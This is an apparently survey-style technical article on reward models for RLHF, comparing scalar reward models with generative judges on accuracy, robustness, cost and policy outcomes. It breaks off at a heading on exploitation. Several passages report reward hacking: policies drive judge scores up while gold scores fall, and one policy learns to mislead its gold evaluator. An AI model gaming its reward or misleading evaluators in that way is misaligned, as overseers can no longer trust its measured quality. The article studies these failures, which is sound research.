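| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Rescaling the scores to match the reference more closely raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because the order of the answers stayed the same. Adding obviously bad answers to the test set also raised the overall correlation, from 0.47 to 0.82 for GPT-5, without improving the judge.

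When there were only two answers, comparing them directly recovered much of the information missing from separate scores. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 tied 59.8% when it scored the answers separately and 3.9% when it compared them directly, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference had a preference, the direct comparison matched that preference 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often tell apart answers that it had given the same score.

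The evidence for using comparisons with four answers is mixed. Combining the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any prompts had a complete set of comparisons. In a stricter test that compared every pair under a fixed token budget, comparisons did worse than separate scores for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5. A builder with a limited budget therefore has to test both methods with the number of answers they plan to use.

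Landesberg did not train any policies, but GRPO depends on the same differences between answers to the same prompt. The closest match to GRPO's conditions was a small trial in which one model wrote all four answers to each of 24 prompts. The judge recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain, despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The exact figure is unreliable with so few prompts, but answers from a single policy tend to be similar, and a judge has the most trouble telling similar answers apart.

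## Testing accuracy, stability and cost

A reward-model benchmark is a set of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, that should be new to the model. A scalar model gets an item right if it scores the chosen answer higher, and a pairwise judge if it names that answer as the winner. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give the usual formula:

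accuracy = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × pairs tied) / all pairs

When the task is to pick the better of two answers, a model that guesses gets 50%, and so does one that gives every answer the same score. An accuracy of 75% is therefore halfway between guessing and perfection. Guessing is less likely to succeed when the task is to put several answers in order, with a chance of one in six for three answers and one in 24 for four.

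### What a benchmark score means

RewardBench averages accuracy over four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. With 2,985 pairs, a model that is right 90% of the time has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, so a lead of less than a point is weak evidence that one model is better. RewardBench 2 followed in 2025. RM-Bench, in which the worse answers are attractively styled, covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. JudgeBench tests judges on difficult pairs.

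A good benchmark score is weak evidence that a reward model will pick the best of several answers. Scores on *RMB*, another benchmark, have a moderate rank correlation with success at that task (0 to 0.7, where 1 means that the two rankings match). *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* reports a correlation of −0.4 to 0.4 for RewardBench. Landesberg's results suggest one likely reason, which is that a policy's answers to the same prompt resemble each other more than the answers in a benchmark pair do.

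Scores also mean less if the test pairs, or close variants of them, were in the training data. This contamination is hard to rule out when training sets contain millions of public pairs. Even without exact copies, the effect can be large. Razin and colleagues trained six small scalar models on 2,000 general chat pairs, and the models averaged 51.3% on 200 mathematics pairs from RewardBench. When they instead trained the same language models on 1,000 pairs from a different mathematics benchmark, the average rose to 98.8%, while accuracy on chat was about 49%. Whether or not the two mathematics sets share problems, a leaderboard that showed only the 98.8% would make models that are accurate only in a narrow area look excellent overall. Choosing which saved version of a model to release by its benchmark score, as the HelpSteer2 researchers did, also makes that score less meaningful, though to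 a lesser degree.

### The same training data for both kinds of model

Published reward models usually differ in data, size and base model all at once, so comparisons that hold these fixed deserve the most weight. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained scalar models and answer-only pairwise judges from the same two Llama models on the same 400,000 preference pairs. They tested them on 1,000 held-out pairs from the training dataset and on two benchmarks from other sources. (HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.)

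| Model | Held-out pairs | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 8B | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Answer-only judge, 8B | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Scalar, 3B | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Answer-only judge, 3B | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |

The scalar models did better than the judges on familiar data but worse on new data. The judges' lead of about six points on RewardBench is too large to be chance, and at 8 billion parameters the judge was ahead in all four categories. The scalar models' lead of 2.5 to 3 points on familiar data is less certain because each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, but it appeared at both model sizes.

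The loss can't explain the difference. Suppose the judge's final layer gives the letters A and B the raw scores z_A and z_B, and A is correct. Wang, Gan and colleagues show that the judge's loss is then

−log σ(z_A − z_B) + ε(z_A − z_B)

where ε is the share of probability that training assigns to the wrong letter, a technique called label smoothing. With ε at zero this is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss, and with ε at 0.1 it is the soft-label loss with a target of 0.9. What differs is that the judge reads the two answers together and keeps its original output layer. It also reads every test pair in both orders and averages the results. So the experiment compares more than a number with a letter, and the judge's advantage could come from seeing the answers side by side.

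Changes to the training recipe mattered about as much as the type of model. In the full GRAM method, the model first learns to write both answers to a prompt, which needs no preference labels, and then trains as a judge with label smoothing. At 8 billion parameters, this raised the judge's accuracy to 70.4%, 85.1% and 85.4% on the three tests, ahead of the plain scalar model even on familiar data. Adding a text-generation loss to the scalar model's training raised its accuracy to 72.7%, 77.4% and 79.7% at the same size, but lowered it on all three tests at 3 billion parameters.

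Judges that reason before deciding can also outperform scalar models on familiar data, at least where the answers are checkable. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* collects nine comparisons from separate experiments by Zhang's and Khalifa's groups. In each, a scalar model and a judge with the same base model help a policy find correct solutions in mathematics, science or code. The judge did better in all nine, by 2.4 to 9 points, with an average lead of 4.7 points on familiar kinds of problem and 5.4 on unfamiliar ones.

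I would not read much into the exact sizes of these gains.

The survey takes eight of the nine scalar figures from published charts. A three-point gain on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, amounts to about one problem in 30. The tasks also suit a judge that can work through a solution step by step, and none of them resembles choosing between two emails.

A language model that solves problems well usually judges solutions well too, but not consistently, so builders should test its judging directly. In the survey's experiment, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 45.4% at solving mathematics and coding problems and GPT-4o averaged 18.0%, yet GPT-4o scored slightly higher at judging whether a mathematical solution was correct (75.3% against 73.6%).

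Without matched conditions, neither kind has a clear lead: in *Skill-RM*, Skywork's scalar model ranked between two generative judges.

### Where the score comes from

Small design choices can change how a reward model generalises, even when its output is a single number. A policy trained with DPO can also score answers, using the estimated reward from its loss. Razin and colleagues call this an implicit reward model and compare it with two explicit ones, the usual scalar model and a pointwise generative judge. The judge's prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability of "Yes", with no written reasoning. The table shows average accuracy over six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

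| Trained on | Tested on | Scalar | Yes/No judge | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

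The scalar model and the Yes/No judge did equally well on new data after training on chat. The judge's advantage in *GRAM* therefore doesn't follow from using a language model's own vocabulary. Reading both answers together is a plausible cause, although *GRAM* also used 200 times as many training pairs.

The implicit model's trouble with rewording has a clearer explanation. If training changes only the output layer, one step on a preference pair changes a scalar model's score for some new answer by

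step size × (1 − σ(d)) × h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where d is the score difference on the training pair and each h is the network's internal state for an answer. Internal states tend to reflect meaning, so an answer that means the same as the chosen one gains too, whatever its wording. An implicit model depends on the probabilities of particular words. Making "yes" more probable takes probability away from other words that could stand in the same place, including "certainly".

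In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues taught models to prefer answers ending in "yes" or "sure" to answers ending in "no" or "never". They then tested the models on "certainly" and "absolutely" against "not really" and "nope". The scalar models and the Yes/No judges were right every time. The implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, so training had reversed their preference on the reworded answers.

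Some researchers had instead blamed the implicit model's need to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. To test this, Razin and colleagues used a puzzle that asks for a route through a network visiting every point once and returning to the start. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for the scalar model. It never produced a valid route itself, so recognising good answers evidently didn't require being able to write them.

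Implicit models did better than both kinds of explicit model when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. But implicit models did worst when answers were worded in new ways, and a policy constantly produces new wordings during training.

### Rewording, translation and typing errors

Explicit models lose accuracy under rewording too. The accuracy of Razin and colleagues' scalar models fell from 75.2% to 68.7% when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers. The survey describes a test by Levine and colleagues in which replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. Translating the prompts instead lowered it only to 70.3%.

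In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test on 26 published models, of which 21 were scalar, three were generative and two were trained with DPO. They made ten kinds of change to pairs from RM-Bench. Five affected the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five affected the answers, such as synonyms, translation or added formatting. For each pair, they measured the model's confidence in the right answer, σ(score difference), before and after the change. The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops.

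On the chat pairs, translating the answers significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, using synonyms did so for 20, and lengthening the answers did so for only four. Zang and colleagues count 21 models as failing overall, although their results show at least one significant drop for 22. Among the other subjects, confidence held up best in mathematics and code and worst in safety.

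High benchmark accuracy did not guarantee stability. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had effect sizes of 0.45 for synonyms and 0.55 for translation, compared with medians of 0.33 and 0.47 for all the scalar models. The three generative judges were more stable, with no effect size above 0.27 for either change. Model size could be part of the explanation, because two of the judges have at least 70 billion parameters, and three scalar models with 27 to 34 billion parameters had no significant drop.

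A reward model can lose confidence without making more mistakes. If a score difference shrinks from 3 to 1, confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.73 but the ranking stays the same. If every gap in a group shrinks by the same factor, GRPO's advantages don't change either. Confidence also can't fall far if it was low from the start. Developers can run a simpler version of the test by rewording a few hundred held-out pairs and counting how many rankings flip.

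### New subjects and long documents

A reward model's accuracy on a new subject depends on how far that subject is from its training data. The survey reports that a model trained to check steps in mathematics also worked in physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. Collecting a few labels in the new subject can help a great deal if the model has already been trained on unlabelled data. With 5,000 labelled summaries, Wang, Gan and colleagues reached 71.6% accuracy from a model that had gone through GRAM's unlabelled training stage, and 56.5% from one that had not.

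Long inputs are a separate problem, and the clearest evidence of it comes from generative judges. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, by giving them a document, a question about it and two answers. With less than 1,000 tokens of context, most did well, and one was right nearly every time. At 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell below 50% for all four, and the 70-billion-parameter models did little better than an 8-billion-parameter one.

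A judge that guessed would score near 50%, so lower scores suggest another fault. Tang and colleagues found that judges given long inputs often ignored the required output format, ignored the document, or wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored zero on one task. A program that reads verdicts would get nothing usable from such a judge, and a developer who checks only the average reward might not notice.

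To address this, Tang and colleagues first have a strong model judge the answers using only the relevant passages. They then put the discarded passages back, which gives a long training example with a reliable verdict. Further training favours explanations that agree with their verdicts. On seven kinds of pairwise task, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average from 41.9% to 61.3%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 58.8%. The test's labels come from automatic measures such as word overlap with a reference answer, so some of the remaining error may be due to the test itself.

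Safety judges also have difficulty with unfamiliar material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges that classify answers as harmful or harmless against 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy was often close to chance.

### Counting the cost of one update

If one GRPO update uses 64 prompts of 200 tokens and samples eight 400-token answers to each, the policy writes 204,800 tokens and the reward model evaluates 512 answers. This example assumes that a reasoning judge writes 900 tokens per evaluation, about the number the survey reports for RM-R1 on RewardBench. Writing each token takes one forward pass through the network, while a single pass can read a whole prompt and answer. The table leaves out the judge's instructions.

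| Method | Evaluations | Tokens read | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 512 | 307,200 | 512 |
| Answer-only judge, each answer against one reference in both orders | 1,024 | 1,024,000 | 1,024 |
| Reasoning judge, one answer at a time | 512 | 307,200 | 460,800 |
| Reasoning judge, every pair once | 1,792 | 1,792,000 | 1,612,800 |

The reasoning judge that scores one answer at a time generates more than twice as many tokens as the policy, and the one that compares every pair generates nearly eight times as many. Eight votes per pair would bring the total to 12.9 million tokens.

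The number of passes overstates the difference in computation. The pointwise reasoning judge makes 900 times as many passes as the scalar model but processes only 2.5 times as many tokens (768,000, counting those read and written). The practical gap lies between these two ratios, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. In one comparison that the survey cites, a scalar model took 18.7 seconds for 1,000 samples and a generative one took 92.5 seconds. In another, the scalar model took under 0.1 seconds per task and the generative one took over 10 seconds.

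Judging also accounts for only part of the time it takes to train a policy. In *RRC*, even a judge that compared every pair lengthened the whole run by only about 60%. Training the reward model takes additional compute, from a few GPU-hours to several thousand in the reports that the survey collects. The highest figures are mostly for large general-purpose models and those trained with reinforcement learning.

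### Asking a judge only about uncertain cases

A builder can combine the two kinds of model by scoring every case with a scalar model and sending only some to a judge. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends sending the judge cases that are uncertain, high-stakes or near the top of the ranking.

The scalar model's scores can be used to identify uncertain pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of less than 0.41 means that neither answer has more than a 60% chance of winning. If the judge compares only pairs this close, and they make up a tenth of the 1,792 pairs in the example, it makes 179 comparisons and writes about 161,000 tokens instead of 1.6 million. If the policy's answers become more alike, more pairs will be close and the judge will have to write more. With half the pairs uncertain, it would write about 806,000 tokens.

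One way to combine the verdicts with the scores is to reward each answer with its average chance of beating the others in its group, using the scalar model's probability for clear pairs and the judge's verdict for close ones. Suppose three replies to the professor score 3.0, 1.0 and 0.9. Their average chances of winning are 0.89, 0.32 and 0.29. For the close pair, the judge prefers the third reply to the second. If its verdict is treated as certain, the rewards become 0.89, 0.06 and 0.55, so a narrow decision produces a large gap. If the judge is right on about 70% of such pairs, a probability of 0.7 is more appropriate and gives rewards of 0.89, 0.21 and 0.40.

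Sending the judge only pairs with close scores misses cases where the scalar model is confidently wrong. For example, a model that strongly prefers long apologies would score them far above the alternatives, so those pairs would never go to the judge. A model that predicts a range of scores can help with unfamiliar inputs. The survey describes one whose predictions varied much more on multiplications of large random numbers, which were unlike its training data. Also sending the judge a small random sample of the confident cases would show how often the scalar model is confidently wrong.

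Routing also works only if the judge is better at the cases it receives. For a question about a 10,000-token document, the judges Tang and colleagues tested would have added cost with little benefit.

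## Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

In two controlled studies from 2026, a less accurate judge sometimes trained a policy with a higher rating than a more accurate judge did. This matters because a builder who has tested several judges will probably pick the most accurate one to train the policy. The studies also seem to contradict each other, because reasoning judges did better in one and answer-only judges did better in the other.

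### A study that favours reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues had their gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, score about 164,000 answers to general prompts, and used the scores to train Qwen3 models as judges. They trained the answer-only judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to output only the score. They trained the reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then applied reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning mostly fixed formatting, cutting the share of unusable outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

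Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters then learned from these judges through GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. With answer-only judges, every policy ended up reward hacking. The training judge's scores climbed towards the maximum of 9, while the gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but neither the largest judge nor a penalty for moving away from the reference model prevented the fall. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

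Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of one policy's outputs and found that the late rise came from the policy learning to mislead the gold evaluator into giving high scores, not from real improvement. The same 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The judge there is GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

The judges' agreement with the gold evaluator on 738 held-out answers poorly predicted which of them would produce a lasting rise. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

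| Judge | Agreement | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| Answer-only, 14B, with criteria written by the gold evaluator | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation first | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
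| Reasoning, 8B, imitation first | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

At least by the gold evaluator's standard, the judge with the highest agreement in the table failed to train a good policy, while a judge with less than a third as many parameters and nearly four points lower agreement succeeded.

### A study that favours answer-only judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* covers creative writing. Its gold evaluator is a 32-billion-parameter answer-only judge trained on Reddit votes on pairs of stories. The researchers used its verdicts to train Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the verdicts, and the reasoning judges through GRPO, with a reward for each correct verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out stories at every size.

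The policies learned through online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for every prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO trained the policy on the pair. The judge read each pair in both orders, and the trainer dropped the pair if the two verdicts canceled out. Every ten steps, the researchers saved stories from the policy for the gold evaluator to compare and turned the results into Elo ratings. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

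The table shows how far the best snapshot from the answer-only judge's run was ahead of the best one from the reasoning judge's run. The last column converts each lead into an expected win rate.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
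| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

Answer-only judges led in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the lead excludes zero. The intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons, so they don't include variation between training runs, and each setting had only one run per judge. Ratings also fluctuate within a run. In a related comparison, one policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, about as much as the average lead of 126. Averaging each run's five best snapshots reduces this noise, and answer-only judges still lead in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 107.

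Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters gave five-snapshot averages of 1,467, 1,513 and 1,630. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, as the 8-billion judge (1,488) did slightly better than the 14-billion judge (1,437). Larger policies also peaked sooner under a reasoning judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 of 460 and the 8-billion policy around step 130.

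The researchers also saved one reasoning judge at several points in its own training and used each version to train a policy. Over 300 steps, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version from step 250 was 79.2% accurate, but it trained a better policy than the final version did. Training a judge until its accuracy stops rising can therefore lead to a worse policy, though this is a single comparison. Keeping a few earlier versions and trying them takes little extra effort.

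### Judges that resemble their evaluator

The studies differ in almost every respect. One used general prompts, GRPO and scores, while the other used stories, online DPO and comparisons. The choice between scores and comparisons probably doesn't explain the different results. Liu and colleagues also trained pairwise judges, and again the policy trained with the reasoning judge (94.8% accurate) did well by the gold standard, while the one trained with the answer-only judge (90.0%) ended in reward hacking.

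How the reasoning judges learned matters more. In the story study, the gold evaluator writes no reasoning for the judges to imitate, so they learned from its verdicts alone. Liu and colleagues tried nearly the same thing when they skipped the imitation stage, and their policies also ended up reward hacking. In both studies, reasoning judges that learned only from the gold evaluator's final verdicts or scores trained policies poorly.

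Answer-only judges failed in Liu and colleagues' experiments but did well in the story study, possibly because the story study stopped earlier. Liu and colleagues' answer-only judges also raised the gold score at first. In the story study, loosening DPO's constraint on the policy raised the peak rating from 357 at the strictest setting to 1,122 at the loosest, so those policies may not yet have reached the point where further optimisation does harm.

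Alternatively, each gold evaluator may favour policies trained by judges like itself. Reasoning judges produced the higher-scoring policies when the evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it scores, while answer-only judges did so under the story evaluator, which gives its verdict without reasoning first. A judge that works like its evaluator is likely to share some of its errors. If a policy learns to exploit a shared error, both scores go up and the exploit looks like an improvement.

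Liu and colleagues' ablations support this explanation but suggest that a shared format is not enough. The judges that skipped the imitation stage still failed, even though they also reasoned before scoring. At 4 billion parameters, imitation added less than one point of agreement, yet the gold score kept rising with it and fell without it. Giving an answer-only judge the gold evaluator's criteria raised agreement more but didn't help. Learning how the evaluator reasons seems to be what matters, and the misleading outputs show that this can include learning its weaknesses. GPT-4.1 had some of the same weaknesses, so they can't all be specific to gpt-oss-120b.

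Judges that wrote longer reasoning also generally trained policies with higher gold scores. The test compared 8-billion-parameter judges that imitated short, medium and long reasoning, writing about 43 tokens, 200 tokens and 982 tokens respectively. Agreement rose with length, from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, so the higher gold scores could be due to longer reasoning, higher accuracy or both.

In the story study, a second evaluator provides a partial check. The researchers took the best-rated snapshots from two settings with a 4-billion-parameter policy and had a much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories. The policies trained with answer-only judges won 42, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. The paper fairly calls this inconclusive about which policy is better. However, the Elo leads in those two settings imply about 60 wins out of 80, well above the top of that interval, so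 the second evaluator evidently did not favor those policies as strongly as the gold evaluator did.

The second evaluator was also an answer-only model, so a general tendency of answer-only evaluators to favor answer-only judges can't fully explain the preference either. The preference may be specific to one evaluator and the judges trained on its labels. The second evaluator also had different instructions, which could explain some of the gap. A high gold rating didn't guarantee good fiction. When the policy and judge had 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best snapshot began with the same line.

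A direct test would be to grade each study's policies with two gold evaluators, one that reasons and one that doesn't, and with human raters. Neither study did this. The story paper includes a side experiment with a reasoning evaluator, but that experiment used untrained judges on general prompts, so it can't replace the direct test.

### Errors on the policy's own answers

Accuracy counts errors and gives each the same weight, but some errors affect the policy much more than others. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* derives this for DPO. Let Δ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the better answer than that of the worse one. The loss is −log σ(βΔ) if the judge picks the right answer and −log σ(−βΔ) if it picks the wrong one, and the gradients of these two losses differ by

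β × gradient of Δ

This gradient depends on the pair, so two judges with equal error rates can move the policy in different directions if they get different pairs wrong.

Suppose two judges of emails to the professor are each right on 90% of test pairs. The first makes its errors at random, and over many pairs they mostly cancel out. The second is wrong whenever only one of the two emails contains a needless apology, which happens in 10% of the test pairs, so its errors all train the policy to apologize needlessly. Once the policy has partly learned this habit, perhaps half of its new pairs will contain one email with a needless apology and one without. The judge will then be right on only 50% of the new pairs, although its benchmark score will still be 90%.

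In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between a policy's own answers and those in a dataset. They trained five scalar reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy, and used a larger reward model as the gold evaluator.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Reward variance |
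|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| None | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Gold evaluator | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| Gold evaluator with compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Among the five trained models, the one with the highest accuracy on the dataset had the lowest accuracy on the policy's answers. Razin and colleagues found that models with this combination were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking. Developers can check for this by labelling a few hundred pairs of the policy's answers, and repeating this during training because the answers change.

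Some reward model errors even help the policy improve. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy in which the pull towards each reply is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose 1% of a policy's replies are excellent, with a true reward of 1, 30% are adequate, with a reward of 0.8, and the rest are bad, with a reward of −1. The average is −0.44. The pull towards excellent replies is 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.014, and the pull towards adequate ones is 0.3 × 1.24, or 0.37. The policy moves towards adequate replies and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives adequate replies −1, only excellent replies have a positive pull, so the policy moves directly towards them.

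The same analysis explains why many errors do no harm. If an answer's score is wrong but still below the policy's average, training usually won't make that answer more likely. If the policy almost never writes an answer, its score hardly matters. The proof about adequate replies treats the answers as unrelated, but an excellent email has much in common with an adequate one, and Shang and colleagues show that such similarity can remove the delay.

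They did find a related effect in a real language model. They used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write answers that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave partial credit, half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only if the answer met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the stricter reward taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. The paper also reports exceptions in which partial credit worked better, so a builder whose judge gives partial credit has to try both rewards.

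### Rewards that are too close together

The last column of the table above suggests another reason why accuracy can mislead. Reward variance is the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's mean reward for the same prompt. It is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, even if the order is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

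(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls to an eighth, this minimum time doubles.

They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each reward model in the table. The model with compressed scores has perfect accuracy, yet the policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models worked better than the gold evaluator. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because the gold score levels off sooner, and may fall, when the policy is trained against a trained reward model.

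After one pass, the improvement in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative figure is largely due to the artificial model with compressed scores, and the comparison includes very few models, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and the gold score did not rise as much. The best reward model also differed between policies.

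The effect of compressed scores depends on the training algorithm. These experiments used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If four replies score 6, 7, 7 and 8, the best one gets an advantage of 1.33. If they score 7.0, 7.1, 7.1 and 7.2, it gets 0.13, so the update is ten times weaker for the same ranking. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes this difference, so compressed scores are mainly a problem there when they produce exact ties or are close enough for noise to change the order.

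Reward variance is therefore unlikely to explain the conflict between the two judge studies. One used GRPO, and the other used online DPO, which receives only the judge's choice. The nearest equivalent to reward variance in online DPO is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same response in both orders.

### How well benchmarks predict the result

Published correlations between benchmark accuracy and policy quality range from strong to slightly negative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy was the best predictor among the measures it tested, and its benchmark correlated at 0.77 with human preferences between the trained policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, compared three benchmarks with the results of PPO training and found rank correlations of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37.

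*RewardBench 2* (2025) helps explain why studies find such different correlations. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with success at picking the best of 16 answers. The researchers then used 17 scalar reward models to train policies with PPO. Weak reward models produced weak policies, but all the decent ones, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, produced policies of about the same quality. A study that includes some very poor reward models will therefore tend to find a strong correlation, while one that compares only good ones may find almost none.

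Some high-scoring models also failed to improve the policy at all. This happened mostly when the reward model and the policy started from different base models, and to a lesser degree when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts. The researchers advise builders to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

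The effect of a reward model's accuracy is easier to predict when the model is used to pick the best of several answers, because the policy doesn't change. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this task, but not always for reinforcement learning.

Shang and colleagues used their theory to try to improve the accuracy measure. Their version does not count a ranking error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average reward, since such an answer is unlikely to become more common. They trained each of four policies with 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the policies' gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Short trial runs of policy training are still more informative than any of these measures, but they require a way to grade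 the resulting policies.

### Policies trained with a scalar model

Neither judge study includes a scalar reward model. Two earlier papers do, and in both the generative judge trained the better policy, although in one it was less accurate than the scalar model.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a scalar model with a pairwise reasoning judge on Chinese creative writing. The scalar model was more accurate, at 64.7% against 57.5% on one set of stories and essays. Each was used to train a policy, starting from a model with only pre-training. The policy trained with the judge scored 3.84 on an in-house test, and the one trained with the scalar model scored 2.83. The scalar model's policy had begun to produce unreadable text, but it scored higher on a public writing benchmark, at 8.87 against 8.29. Jia and colleagues attribute that higher score to reward hacking.

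The gap was much smaller, 3.93 against 3.69, when both policies started from a model that had already learned to write from examples. People who compared the two on 166 prompts preferred the judge's policy 28 times and the scalar model's 18 times, and called the other 120 a tie. A split of 28 to 18 could easily be chance. The comparison is also uneven, because the scalar model learned from about 200,000 pairs and the judge from about 10,000, and the policies were trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms. The in-house test relies on another scalar model, which the same company trained for the purpose.

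*Think-RM* (2025) is better controlled because it trains a scalar model and several judges from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on the same 6,000 pairs from HelpSteer2. The table compares the scalar model with a judge trained on short human-written explanations and one trained to reason at length. The last column shows the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 24.5% before training.

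| Reward model | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.6% | 78.1% | 27.5% |
| Judge, short explanations | 81.0% | 80.8% | 31.9% |
| Judge, long reasoning | 81.5% | 86.4% | 31.6% |

Here the judges were more accurate than the scalar model and trained better policies. But as in *RRC*, the judges compared answers while the scalar model scored each answer alone, so the lead of about four points may come from the comparisons. For policy training, the short-explanation judge also voted four times on each pair.

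The two judges make a cleaner comparison. The long-reasoning judge was 5.6 points more accurate on RewardBench, but the policy trained with it was no better than the other judge's after correcting for length. Both policies were trained on prompts from a different dataset, which contains helpful and harmless conversations. On test pairs from that dataset, the judges' accuracies were 64.4% and 65.0%, so the long-reasoning judge had almost no advantage on the kind of prompt the policies trained on.

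## How policies exploit reward models, and how to check for it

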